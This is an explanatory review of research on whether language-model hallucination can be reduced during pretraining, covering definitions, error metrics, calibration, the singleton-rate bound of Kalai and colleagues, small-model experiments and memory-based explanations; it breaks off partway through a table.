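# Can Hallucination in Language Models Be Reduced During Pretraining?

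## What counts as a hallucination, and where in training could one act?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When asked for a fact it never learned, it often produces an answer that is fluent, specific and wrong. Researchers call such answers hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries, it gave three different wrong dates.

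Most work on hallucinations tries to catch or correct them in a finished model. Reducing them earlier, during pretraining, is less explored. Whether this can work depends on what happens at that stage and on what counts as a hallucination.

### How a model learns from text

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *I Don't Know* (Cohen, Dobler and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "Paris is the capital of", which should continue with "France". If the model gives "France" a probability of 0.8, the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. If it gives "France" only 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce this penalty.

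The average of this penalty over the training text is the cross-entropy loss, which Kalai and colleagues write as

L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)], with x drawn from p.

Here p is the distribution of the training text, x is a piece of text drawn from it, and p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to x. For a long passage, the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token, so the formula repeats the Paris calculation across the whole corpus.

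The formula contains no term for truth. If the corpus read "Paris is the capital of Germany", the same arithmetic would push the model towards "Germany". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, points out that the model is trained only on examples of fluent language, with no labels for true and false. The loss also shapes the model's confidence. If a phrase continues one way seven times in ten and another way the other three, the model gets the lowest average penalty by assigning probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Kalai and colleagues prove that this kind of fitting produces errors even when every sentence in the corpus is true.

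### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. It applies the loss above to a huge and varied corpus and produces a base model, which can continue a text but hasn't been trained to act as an assistant. That training happens in post-training, when developers show the model example answers and then reward it for preferred ones. Once people are using the model, its parameters normally stay fixed, though developers can still change how it picks its words or let it look up documents (retrieval).

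The term "midtraining" has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes training as a series of phases on ever smaller datasets, and uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes midtraining from continued pretraining. In the survey, midtraining keeps some of the original data in the mix and continues the original learning-rate schedule so that the model doesn't lose earlier abilities. Continued pretraining adds text from a particular domain without these precautions, and can weaken the model's general abilities. Other researchers use "continued pretraining" more loosely, for any further training on text before a pretrained model becomes an assistant. This looser sense covers both and is more useful here, because the important distinction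 for hallucination is whether a method is applied to an untrained model or to one that has already learned many facts.

### Several things called hallucination

In the plainest sense, a hallucination is a plausible statement that is false about the world. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, so a model that gives it as "03-07" is hallucinating. The word "plausible" excludes gibberish, which good models rarely produce.

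*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination differently, as output that conflicts with the model's training data (an extrinsic hallucination) or with the prompt (an intrinsic one). Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place. If it answers "Tokyo", it is wrong, but the answer doesn't count as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. A true answer can also be a hallucination under this definition. If a prompt includes a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is a hallucination because it conflicts with the document.

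If a corpus has no errors, the two definitions nearly coincide because, as Kalai and colleagues note, a false statement cannot be grounded in true text. Real corpora contain many errors, which can ground false statements, so the definitions differ.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use a narrower meaning in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They study confabulations, which are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D. They distinguish confabulations from errors that a model repeats consistently because it learned them from bad data, and they think lumping the two together is unhelpful. The distinction matters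 for pretraining because the two may well need different remedies.

Instability may be a poor stand-in for hallucination in general. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 measures of a model's uncertainty, some based on disagreement between repeated answers, on four benchmarks. The link with hallucination varied widely and was often weak. The three models tested were small and old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones, but the result is a reason not to treat a fall in uncertainty as a fall in false statements.

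In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) propose redefining hallucinations as confident errors. A wrong answer that opens with an honest "I'm not sure, but" would no longer count.

What counts as a reduction depends on these choices. Suppose a developer deletes every page that repeats some popular myth, and the model stops repeating it. The model now states fewer falsehoods, but it hasn't improved by the HalluLens definition, which doesn't count an answer as a hallucination if some part of the training data supports it. Confabulation hasn't changed either, because the model used to give the myth every time. If further training instead makes a model always answer G12D when asked about sotorasib, it has stopped confabulating but is now always wrong. Hedging can lower the number of confident errors without changing the number of false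 answers.

Most question-answering benchmarks count falsehoods, and a plausible falsehood that a model presents as true is the ordinary sense of the word.

### Counting wrong answers

Abstention means declining to answer, for example with "I don't know". Once a model can abstain, a single score no longer describes its performance. Suppose two models have learned the same facts and face the same 100 questions. Both are fairly confident on 50 of them, and each gets 40 right and 10 wrong. Both have low confidence on the other 50, where Model A abstains and Model B guesses, getting 5 right and 45 wrong.

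| | Model A: abstains when unsure | Model B: always guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 45 |
| Wrong | 10 | 55 |
| "I don't know" | 50 | 0 |
| Accuracy (right ÷ all questions) | 40% | 45% |
| Wrong ÷ all questions | 10% | 55% |
| Wrong ÷ questions attempted | 20% | 55% |
| Wrong ÷ questions not answered correctly | 17% | 100% |

Model B has the higher accuracy, the score most leaderboards use, but it gives more than five times as many wrong answers. The last three rows are all used as a "hallucination rate" or "error rate". OpenAI divides wrong answers by all questions, while Bang and colleagues divide them by the questions attempted. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 expert-level questions, divide them by the questions the model did not get fully right, including abstentions and partly correct answers. Their rate measures how often a model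 gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one.

Real models behave much like the invented pair. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The newer model's rate of wrong answers is 49 points lower as a share of all questions, but only about 22 points lower as a share of attempted questions (54% against 76%), because more than half of its answers are still wrong.

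The choice of denominator can even erase a difference between models. Jackson and colleagues report hallucination rates of 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 81% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, with accuracies of 16% and 39%. These figures imply that roughly half of the answers each model attempted were wrong, and that Haiku's rate is lower because it attempted far fewer questions.

### Calibration, and knowing which answers are wrong

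To abstain well, a model needs some internal signal of when it is likely to be wrong. Calibration is one property of such a signal. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, for example if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Pretraining tends to produce calibration because the expected cross-entropy loss is lowest when predicted probabilities match actual frequencies.

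Even perfectly calibrated confidence may not help identify which answers to discard. Yona and colleagues describe a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong answers have the same confidence. Separating them requires discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

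Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. The model had to give up 52% of its correct answers to bring its errors down to 5% by abstaining. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more. Published methods mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. The losses depend on how the simulation spreads confidence across answers, so they are a rough guide to how many correct answers a model gives up by abstaining when it is mediocre at telling them from its errors.

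### What "reduced during pretraining" could mean

A change to pretraining might lower the number of falsehoods because the model knows more facts. Give both models in the table ten more facts, all from the questions on which they were unsure. Model B now has fewer occasions to guess, and its wrong answers fall from 55 to about 46. Model A gets 50 right instead of 40, with the same 10 wrong. (Oddly, its hallucination rate on the AA-Omniscience formula goes up, from 17% to 20%, because there are now fewer questions it fails to answer correctly.)

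Or the model might get better at detecting which questions it can't answer correctly, without learning any new facts about the world. Model A answered ten questions confidently but wrongly. If it abstained on eight of them and kept all its correct answers, it would have 40 right, 2 wrong and 58 abstentions.

A model might also simply answer less often when it doesn't know. Model B turns into Model A this way, with no change in what it knows or in how well it can tell whether it knows. If it refuses even more often, it starts to lose correct answers too. In the HalluLens tests, Llama-3.1-8B refused 83% of the questions. It was wrong on 48% of those it attempted, compared with 85% for the similar-sized Qwen2.5-7B, but it got only 9% of all the questions right, compared with Qwen's 13%.

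Yona and colleagues argue that most progress on factual questions has come from models learning more facts, and they conjecture that a model's ability to recognise what it doesn't know is inherently harder to improve. Researchers disagree about whether abstaining counts as reducing hallucination. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue that teaching a model to say "I don't know" only hides its hallucinations, while OpenAI argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. Much of this disagreement is about goals. Liu and colleagues want the model to learn the answer, which abstaining doesn't achieve. But if the harm is that a reader believes something false, an honest "I don't know" prevents it.

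### Prevention, mitigation and methods in between

*Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, August 2026), a survey, defines mitigation as whatever developers do after the core pretraining, and prevention as what they do before or during it, such as cleaning the data or building in factual grounding. The distinction is sensible, but the survey applies it inconsistently. Its chapter on prevention includes fine-tuning, prompt design and ways of choosing words when the model answers, all of which come after pretraining. It puts reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard part of post-training, under mitigation, but the fine-tuning of Llama 2 under prevention. Readers therefore can't tell from the label "prevention" whether anyone changed pretraining, and have to check which model the experimenters started from.

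The same caution applies to papers with "pretraining" in their title or abstract. PretrainRL lowers the probability of popular wrong answers and raises that of the right ones. Liu and colleagues describe it as a procedure for the continued-training phase, and they ran it on finished base models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. Cohen and colleagues present their "I don't know" token, which a model can predict in place of a doubtful word, as part of a pretraining objective, but they too tested it by training existing models further, on about 1 billion tokens of text.

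They give two reasons for not training from scratch. The first is that training a competitive model that way would have cost too much, a reasonable constraint that most academic work shares. The second matters more for interpreting the results. Their method uses the model's own uncertainty to decide how much probability to move to the new token, and a model that already predicts text well starts out roughly calibrated. A model at the beginning of pretraining is wrong about nearly everything, and their experiments don't show whether the method would work there or would just teach the model to predict "I don't know" everywhere.

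## Why would a model trained only on true text say false things?

Deleting every false sentence from a training corpus would not stop the base model from stating falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, under idealised conditions, for facts that follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues later extended the proof to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised the argument for *Nature* in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

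The claim is hard to prove because some language models never make a factual error. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything is never wrong, and neither is one that recites random documents from an error-free corpus. But pretraining optimises for predicting new text, and both models do that badly. A model that matched the distribution of true text perfectly would also make no errors, but it would need an impractically large amount of data. So the proof has to cover models that learn from a finite corpus and predict unseen text reasonably well.

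### Turning a language model into a classifier

Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with a task that seems easier, labelling a given statement as valid or not. They show that a calibrated model that rarely writes errors could also label statements accurately. So if nobody could accurately label statements about some kind of fact, a calibrated model must write errors about it.

The argument starts from a set of plausible statements, divided into valid ones (V) and errors (E). For one person's birthday, written in a fixed format, V contains one date and E contains 364. The labelling task, called Is-It-Valid, is to decide whether a given statement is valid. Half the time the statement is a valid one drawn from the distribution of the training text, and half the time it is an error picked uniformly at random from E. The misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the share of labels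 that are wrong, so labelling by coin flip gives a rate of 0.5 on average. Pretraining doesn't use labelled examples like these, and the task exists only for the proof.

Any language model can classify statements as valid or invalid, because it assigns a probability p̂(x) to every statement x. It can do so by labeling x valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. For a birthday, 364 of the 365 dates are wrong, so the threshold is 1/364, or about 0.27%. A model that has learned Einstein's birthday assigns nearly all its probability to the right date and almost none to any other, so it labels all 365 dates correctly.

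Kalai and colleagues prove that if the training distribution contains no errors, every base model satisfies

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. Let A be the set of statements to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. Then δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, the gap between how often the model writes statements from A and how often they occur in the training distribution.

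A model that has never seen Kalai's birthday might give each date a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the rule labels every date invalid. The only date it mislabels is the true one, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 0.997, which is almost the same as the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

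If "I don't know" counts as a second valid response and the training text always gives the date, a model that always replies "I don't know" still has a misclassification rate of 0.5, because it labels the true date invalid. But the training text never contains that reply, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. This model avoids errors by being badly calibrated, though not every badly calibrated model does. A model that is certain of one wrong date is wrong every time, and it also has a δ of 1 and a bound below zero.

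### Why the bound holds

The proof splits the statements at the threshold. Above it, the classifier's mistakes are erroneous statements that it labels valid. Each of these makes up 1/(2|E|) of the labelling test, but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the misclassification rate, which explains the factor of 2.

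Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid statements that the classifier rejects. Valid statements make up half of the test, so the frequency of below-threshold statements in the training distribution is twice the share of these mistakes in the test. The model must generate below-threshold statements with a frequency within δ of that. At most |V|/|E| of this probability can go to valid statements, because there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest must go to errors. Adding the parts above and below the threshold gives the bound.

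When the model answers questions, the same steps apply to each one. The ratio |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any question.

None of these steps depends on predicting one word at a time, or on the transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models. The same bound would apply to a different architecture if developers trained it to match the distribution of text.

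### Why pretraining keeps miscalibration small

A large δ would make the bound worthless, but Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small because models are trained to minimize cross-entropy loss. Suppose the statements above the threshold make up 50% of the training distribution but 60% of what the model writes, so δ is 0.1. Multiplying the model's probability for each of these statements by 2/3, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one, lowers their share to 50% and reduces the average loss by about 0.02. This crude adjustment would therefore improve the model's predictions of the text without requiring any new knowledge.

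In general, let s be the factor that multiplies these probabilities. The slope of the loss at s = 1, ignoring its sign, is exactly δ:

δ = |d/ds L(p̂_s)| at s = 1.

If δ isn't zero, some small change in s would lower the loss, so training hasn't reached a minimum. This assumes the model is flexible enough to make that change, which seems a safe assumption for a large neural network.

A small δ is a weak requirement because δ compares two frequencies at a single threshold, whereas the usual measures of calibration compare confidence with accuracy across all confidence levels. A model that gives every possible statement the same probability has a δ of zero even though it has learned nothing. Developers could measure δ by comparing how often the model assigns a probability above the threshold to training samples and to its own samples.

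The best-known evidence that base models are calibrated comes from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, whose plots both papers reprint. OpenAI gave the model multiple-choice questions and compared the probability it assigned to an answer with how often that answer was right. The two matched closely before reinforcement learning and visibly less well afterwards. Kalai and Vempala see this as the trade-off their theory suggests, in which post-training lowers the hallucination rate but damages calibration. The plots are consistent with this explanation but can't establish it, because post-training changes many things at once and answering multiple-choice questions is a different task from writing a fact unaided.

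Evidence from open-ended questions is therefore more relevant. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models are well calibrated about the meaning of their answers, even though training scores only individual tokens, and attributes this to minimising the loss. Calibration about meaning matters here because calibration on tokens alone has little to do with facts. Kalai and Vempala point out that trigram models, which predicted each word from the previous two, were calibrated on tokens but mostly wrote gibberish.

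### Facts that follow no pattern

The worse the classifier does, the more errors the bound implies. Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can separate valid spellings from misspellings and need not make many errors. Arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, have no such patterns. The theorem about them assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen uniformly at random and independently of the others. It also assumes that the training text gives this answer with some fixed probability and otherwise gives "I don't know".

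If the corpus never mentions a person's birthday, training can't have depended on that date, so the proof can treat it as drawn at random after training ended. By then the classifier has already labelled all 365 dates. If it labelled them all invalid, it rejects the true date, and if it labelled them all valid, it accepts 364 false ones. Any mixture does equally badly on average, so the expected misclassification rate for this person is 0.5, which doubles to 1. A calibrated model's error rate is therefore at least roughly the share of questions that text like the training data would answer but the corpus happens not to.

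Nobody can count the facts missing from a corpus directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate their share. Remove one sentence at random from the corpus. The fact it states is now missing from the rest only if no other sentence stated it. So the share of sentences whose fact appears exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next sentence would state a new fact. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate:

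sr = (number of facts that appear exactly once) / N,

where N is the number of training examples. Abstentions don't count as appearances.

The singleton rate is a share of sentences, which is easy to mistake for a share of people. If 20 of 100 sentences about birthdays concern 20 different people and the other 80 repeat the birthdays of eight celebrities, the singleton rate is 20%, although 20 of the 28 people, or 71%, appear only once. The theorem likewise concerns the share of questions, not people, that the model gets wrong when questions come up as often as they do in the text.

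It also doesn't imply that the model gets the singletons wrong. A model might memorise a birthday after a single mention. The errors in the proof are about people who never appear in the training data, and the singletons only indicate how many such people there are. Copying each singleton sentence once would therefore bring the singleton rate to zero without teaching the model any new birthdays. Turing's estimate would no longer work, because it requires sentences drawn independently from the same source.

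### The birthday example in numbers

With a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model for which

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Suppose the singleton rate is 0.20, each birthday has 364 wrong dates, and δ is zero. The second term is then 2/364, or about 0.005. The third term, which allows for chance in which sentences end up in the corpus, depends heavily on N. In this setting N counts only statements about birthdays, not every document in the corpus.

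| Training examples (N) | Allowance for chance | Lower bound, any model | Upper bound, memorising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | −0.71 | 0.33 |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 | 0.21 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.20 |

At 10,000 examples the lower bound is negative, so it gives no information, since an error rate can't be below zero. The bound becomes positive at around 330,000 examples and approaches the singleton rate only in very large datasets. The rule of thumb that a 20% singleton rate implies at least 20% errors is therefore a large-sample approximation. The bound is weak for small datasets because the proof is conservative, so it isn't evidence that they produce fewer hallucinations.

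The last column comes from the second half of the theorem, which shows that the lower bound is nearly the best possible. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, constructs a simple model that memorises every birthday it has seen. For people whose birthdays it hasn't seen, it abstains exactly as often as the training text would and otherwise picks one of the 365 dates at random. This model is perfectly calibrated, and with enough data its error rate is almost equal to the singleton rate.

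The original bound of Kalai and Vempala works less well for birthdays. It has a smaller allowance for chance, 7/√N, but it also subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods. With one true date for every 364 false ones, that term is 0.82, so a singleton rate of 0.20 gives a bound below zero however large the corpus is. Their bound suits facts with an enormous number of false alternatives. Their example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. Nearly any change to the person, food, place, day or reason would make the sentence false.

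### What a developer could change

If the theory is right, adding facts the corpus lacked should reduce errors, because the model then has fewer gaps to fill. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about facts that tend to appear more than once, or about systematic facts such as arithmetic. Their result is compatible with better data helping a lot on some subjects and very little on others.

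Kalai and colleagues argue that removing errors from the corpus and adding "I don't know" responses would not resolve most hallucinations. The memorising model in the table shows one reason. If 30% of the questions about obscure birthdays in the training text are answered with "I don't know", this model gives that answer 30% of the time for people it has never seen, and guesses the other 70% of the time. It has learned how often writers abstain, but not to abstain whenever it lacks the answer itself.

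The remaining option is to make δ large, so that the model no longer matches the frequencies in the text. Post-training can do this, which is why Kalai and colleagues limit their claim of inevitability to base models. Changing the training data is another way to try.

### Testing the theory on small models

The theoretical papers include no pretraining experiments, and Vempala called the work of Kalai and colleagues "entirely theoretical" in a talk presenting it. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the main relationship from that work in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, using models small enough to give them full control over the data.

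Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which choose each word based only on the previous one. The facts were film records with six entries: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They made some records much more common than others, drew 10,000 training examples, and had each model generate 10,000 new records. A record that matched no real film counted as a hallucination. They varied the share of facts that appeared only once, called the singleton rate, by changing how unequal the frequencies were. As the singleton rate went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. That slope is about half of what the singleton rate alone would suggest, which is consistent with the theory because miscalibration also rose.

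A bigram model can splice two real films into a false record because it predicts each word from only the one before, so this result alone is weak evidence about modern models. Miao and Kearns therefore also fine-tuned four pretrained transformers from around 2019, two from Google's T5 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-2 family. They invented 10,000 biographies, each with a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer, and created training sets in which the share of facts that appeared only once ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. When that share was lower, the models learned faster, hallucinated less and recalled facts more accurately.

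These results support the predicted direction, but not a precise formula. Miao and Kearns report that the coefficients varied considerably with the type of model, its size and the data, so they decided against treating the bound as an equation. They also taught new facts to already pretrained models, which may differ from learning facts during pretraining. The test wasn't fully independent of the theory either. Miao and Kearns thank Kalai and Vempala for discussions, and the paper's two listed reviewers have initials and affiliations that match Kalai's and Vempala's.

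### Breaking calibration on purpose

Miao and Kearns then repeated a small, randomly chosen part of the training data to make the models overconfident about it. Giving extra weight to 312 of the 5,000 training examples, or about 6%, halved the bigram models' hallucination rate in some cases. The effect disappeared when they gave extra weight to the entire corpus, because that left the relative frequencies unchanged.

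Miao and Kearns trained T5-Small normally for two-thirds of the run and then repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. On a dataset with 27.65% singletons, the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. This main result doesn't carry over to the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots. Repeating examples late in training made those models hallucinate more, while repeating them early reduced hallucination by 8–10%. Repeating them at both points had little or no effect on any of the four models. They suggest that T5 and GPT-2 respond differently because they process text differently, but they didn't test that explanation.

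How they measured hallucination also limits what the 40% means. The models wrote biographies freely, without being prompted about a particular person. A model can lower its error rate on this test by writing more often about the facts it has seen repeatedly, and Miao and Kearns warn that it may become predisposed to do so. That doesn't help someone who asks about a person the model hasn't learned anything about. When they did prompt T5-Small for specific facts, its accuracy stayed at about the level it had reached before the repetition began, whereas a model trained normally continued to improve slowly. The technique seems mainly to have changed what the model wrote about. It didn't teach the model more facts, and they didn't show that the model had learned to recognise the ones it lacked.

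Miscalibration is an unreliable remedy for hallucination, and a theoretical result from Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, helps explain why. Working in the setting of Kalai and Vempala, they define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it writes a statement that isn't in its training data. If this rate is zero, the model can't hallucinate, because every training statement in this setting is true. Otherwise, it will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated.

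The proof assumes that at most K statements are true, out of a vastly larger number of possible ones, and that nothing in the corpus makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. If U is the set of unseen statements, each of them is then true with a probability of at most K/|U|. If this bound is 1/365 and 10% of a model's output consists of unseen statements, at least 9.97% of its output will be false on average. The model can't get below this by spreading the 10% across many unseen statements or concentrating it on one, because nearly all of them are false and it has no way of picking out the true ones.

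Das and Srivastava also close a gap in the earlier theory. Without an extra assumption about the probabilities of unseen facts, one of Kalai and Vempala's bounds weakens as the corpus grows and eventually gives no information. This left open whether a large enough corpus could eliminate hallucination. The new bound doesn't depend on corpus size. More data can still reduce how often a model generates statements that aren't in the corpus, but it doesn't make those statements more reliable.

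This doesn't mean that models should only repeat their training data. In this framework, a statement is true only if the source of the corpus could have produced it, so an accurate sentence that the source would never produce counts as a hallucination. Real models can also work out truths they have never read, such as the sum of two large numbers. In an experiment with 2,350 customer reviews, Das and Srivastava found that the innovation rate closely tracked the hallucination rate, but there a hallucination meant a text that couldn't pass as a review, which is very different from a factual error. They also note that feedback about which new statements are true might reduce hallucination without reducing innovation.

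### What the proof takes for granted

The assumption of error-free data is the least worrying. Kalai and colleagues make it to show that errors arise even under ideal conditions. They expect real text, which contains falsehoods, to produce more errors, though they don't prove this for every corpus.

The theorem about arbitrary facts also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way. This is true of birthdays in a fixed date format, but most facts can be worded in many ways. Kalai and colleagues expect multiple wordings to make hallucination more common. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) similarly notes, in its review of earlier research, that false continuations can become more probable than true ones when the true fact is rare or inconsistently worded. Miao and Kearns used several sentence templates in their biographies and still found the link between singletons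 and hallucination. However, counting singletons in a real corpus would require deciding when two differently worded sentences state the same fact, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to do this.

A more serious problem is the assumption that people ask about each fact as often as it appears in the training text. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and write that error rates may be even higher when it doesn't hold, but they could also be lower. With the same model and corpus, the error rate could be far above the singleton rate if users mostly ask about private individuals, or close to zero if they only ask about Einstein and other celebrities. So we can't predict a deployed model's hallucination rate from the singleton rate of its training text unless we also know what its users ask.

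The facts must also be arbitrary, with no clues to the right answer. A model, like a person, can often guess someone's native language from their name. Such clues let the classifier do better than a coin flip, which weakens the bound. The bound is also weaker when there are few wrong answers. For a yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer, the term 2/|E| equals 2, so the bound is negative whatever the singleton rate. The theorem is strongest for specific details with many plausible alternatives, such as dates, which are also easy for a model to invent convincingly.

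### Errors with other causes

Missing facts are only one reason for a high misclassification rate. A model may also be unable to represent the right answer. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. The model should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence beginning with "He" with "his mind". The two words before the gap are "out of" in both cases, so the model can't tell the sentences apart. If both are equally common and these are the only possible endings, it must be wrong at least half of the time, however much text it is trained on.

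Counting letters is a modern version of the problem. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts, though the word has one. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Since the two models probably had similar training data, the error seems to come from how V3 handles the task rather than from a missing fact.

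Other errors come from a mismatch between training and use. A question about whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may be rare in training text, and a model may answer it as if it were a more familiar question. Some answers are too hard to compute. If an encryption scheme is secure, no efficient model can reliably recover an encrypted message, so it has to abstain or guess. A model can also learn a conspiracy theory from a corpus that repeats it. Cleaning the data addresses only this last cause.

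The statistical account doesn't fully explain invented references. Authors want people to find their work, so the title of an article usually appears on personal web pages, in CVs, in publication databases and in other papers' references. The singleton rate for titles should therefore be low, yet made-up references are among the most notorious hallucinations. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only sets a minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the problem is how models store such facts, since a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles built from the same training data. Kalai and Vempala had already named limited capacity as a possible cause, because even a network with far more parameters than there are articles has to use those parameters for everything else it learns.

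## Do models hallucinate because they run out of room for facts?

The statistical argument is about facts that the corpus never mentions, so it doesn't explain why a model gets a fact wrong after seeing it in training, as happens with the titles of well-indexed articles. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, offer an explanation based on memory. They prove that a model with too little memory gets the lowest loss, as usually measured, by treating some false statements exactly like true ones. This holds even if the training data contains every fact and no errors.

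### The memory needed to recognise a fact

Guo and Li treat judging facts as membership testing. In their description, a few facts are scattered at random through a large set of plausible statements, and the training data identify which statements are facts. After training, the model gives any statement from the set a score between 0 and 1, which is its confidence that the statement is a fact. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays and phone numbers fit this description well.

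Guo and Li also assume a closed world, in which the training data contains every fact and every other statement counts as false. This removes the gaps in the corpus that the earlier proof relied on. A model with unlimited memory could store every fact and reject everything else, so any remaining error comes from a shortage of memory.

Their theorem gives the smallest amount of memory that will do. Let μ_K be the distribution of scores that facts receive, and μ_N the distribution for non-facts. When facts are a tiny share of all plausible statements, the memory needed is

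min KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N) bits per fact,

where the minimum runs over all pairs of distributions that keep the errors within chosen limits. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)).

The divergence is the average extra surprise, in bits, of someone who expects the scores of non-facts but sees the scores of facts. If facts and non-facts get the same scores, the divergence is zero and the model needs no memory, but its scores can't be used to tell the two apart. The better the scores separate facts from non-facts, the more memory the model needs.

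The simplest case is a Bloom filter, a data structure from 1970 that checks whether an item is on a list without storing the list. It accepts every item on the list and mistakenly accepts a fraction e of the items that aren't. Because the filter accepts every fact, the sum has a single term, 1 × log₂(1/e), which is the minimum number of bits per fact for any filter of this kind. The minimum is 6.6 bits if the filter may accept 1% of false statements and 10 bits if it may accept 0.1%, with each additional bit per fact halving the error rate.

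The logarithm comes from searching a numbered list of rules, each of which accepts, say, a random 1% of all statements. A given rule accepts any one fact with a probability of 1 in 100, and all n facts with a probability of 1 in 100ⁿ. Finding a rule that accepts them all therefore takes checking about 100ⁿ rules, and writing down its number takes n × log₂ 100 bits, or about 6.6 bits per fact. Guo and Li use a construction based on this principle to prove that the minimum is achievable.

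Each person has 364 wrong birthdays, so even with a 1% error rate, the filter accepts about 3.6 wrong dates per person, alongside the right one. At 0.1%, it still accepts roughly one wrong date for every three people.

Guo and Li conclude that removing false acceptances altogether would take unlimited memory, but their conclusion depends on an unlimited supply of plausible falsehoods, and the number of possible wrong birthdays is limited. A table can store birthdays without errors using log₂ 365, or about 8.5, bits per person, provided that the list of people is supplied separately. Avoiding errors takes more memory for facts with more alternatives. For example, picking out 10,000 valid ID numbers from the 10 trillion possible 13-digit numbers takes about 31 bits per valid number.

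### Why the errors are confident

A model short of memory could fail in gentler ways than hallucinating, by forgetting some of the facts or expressing doubt about everything. Guo and Li show why log-loss, the penalty behind cross-entropy training, favours neither.

Suppose a model has 6.6 bits per fact, and training gives equal weight to true and false statements. For a score of x, the loss is −ln x if the statement is true and −ln(1 − x) if it is false.

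| How the model uses its memory | Average penalty on facts | Average penalty on non-facts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores every fact and 1% of non-facts at 0.99, and all other non-facts at 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Remembers half of the facts, and scores the other half and nearly all non-facts at 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.96 |
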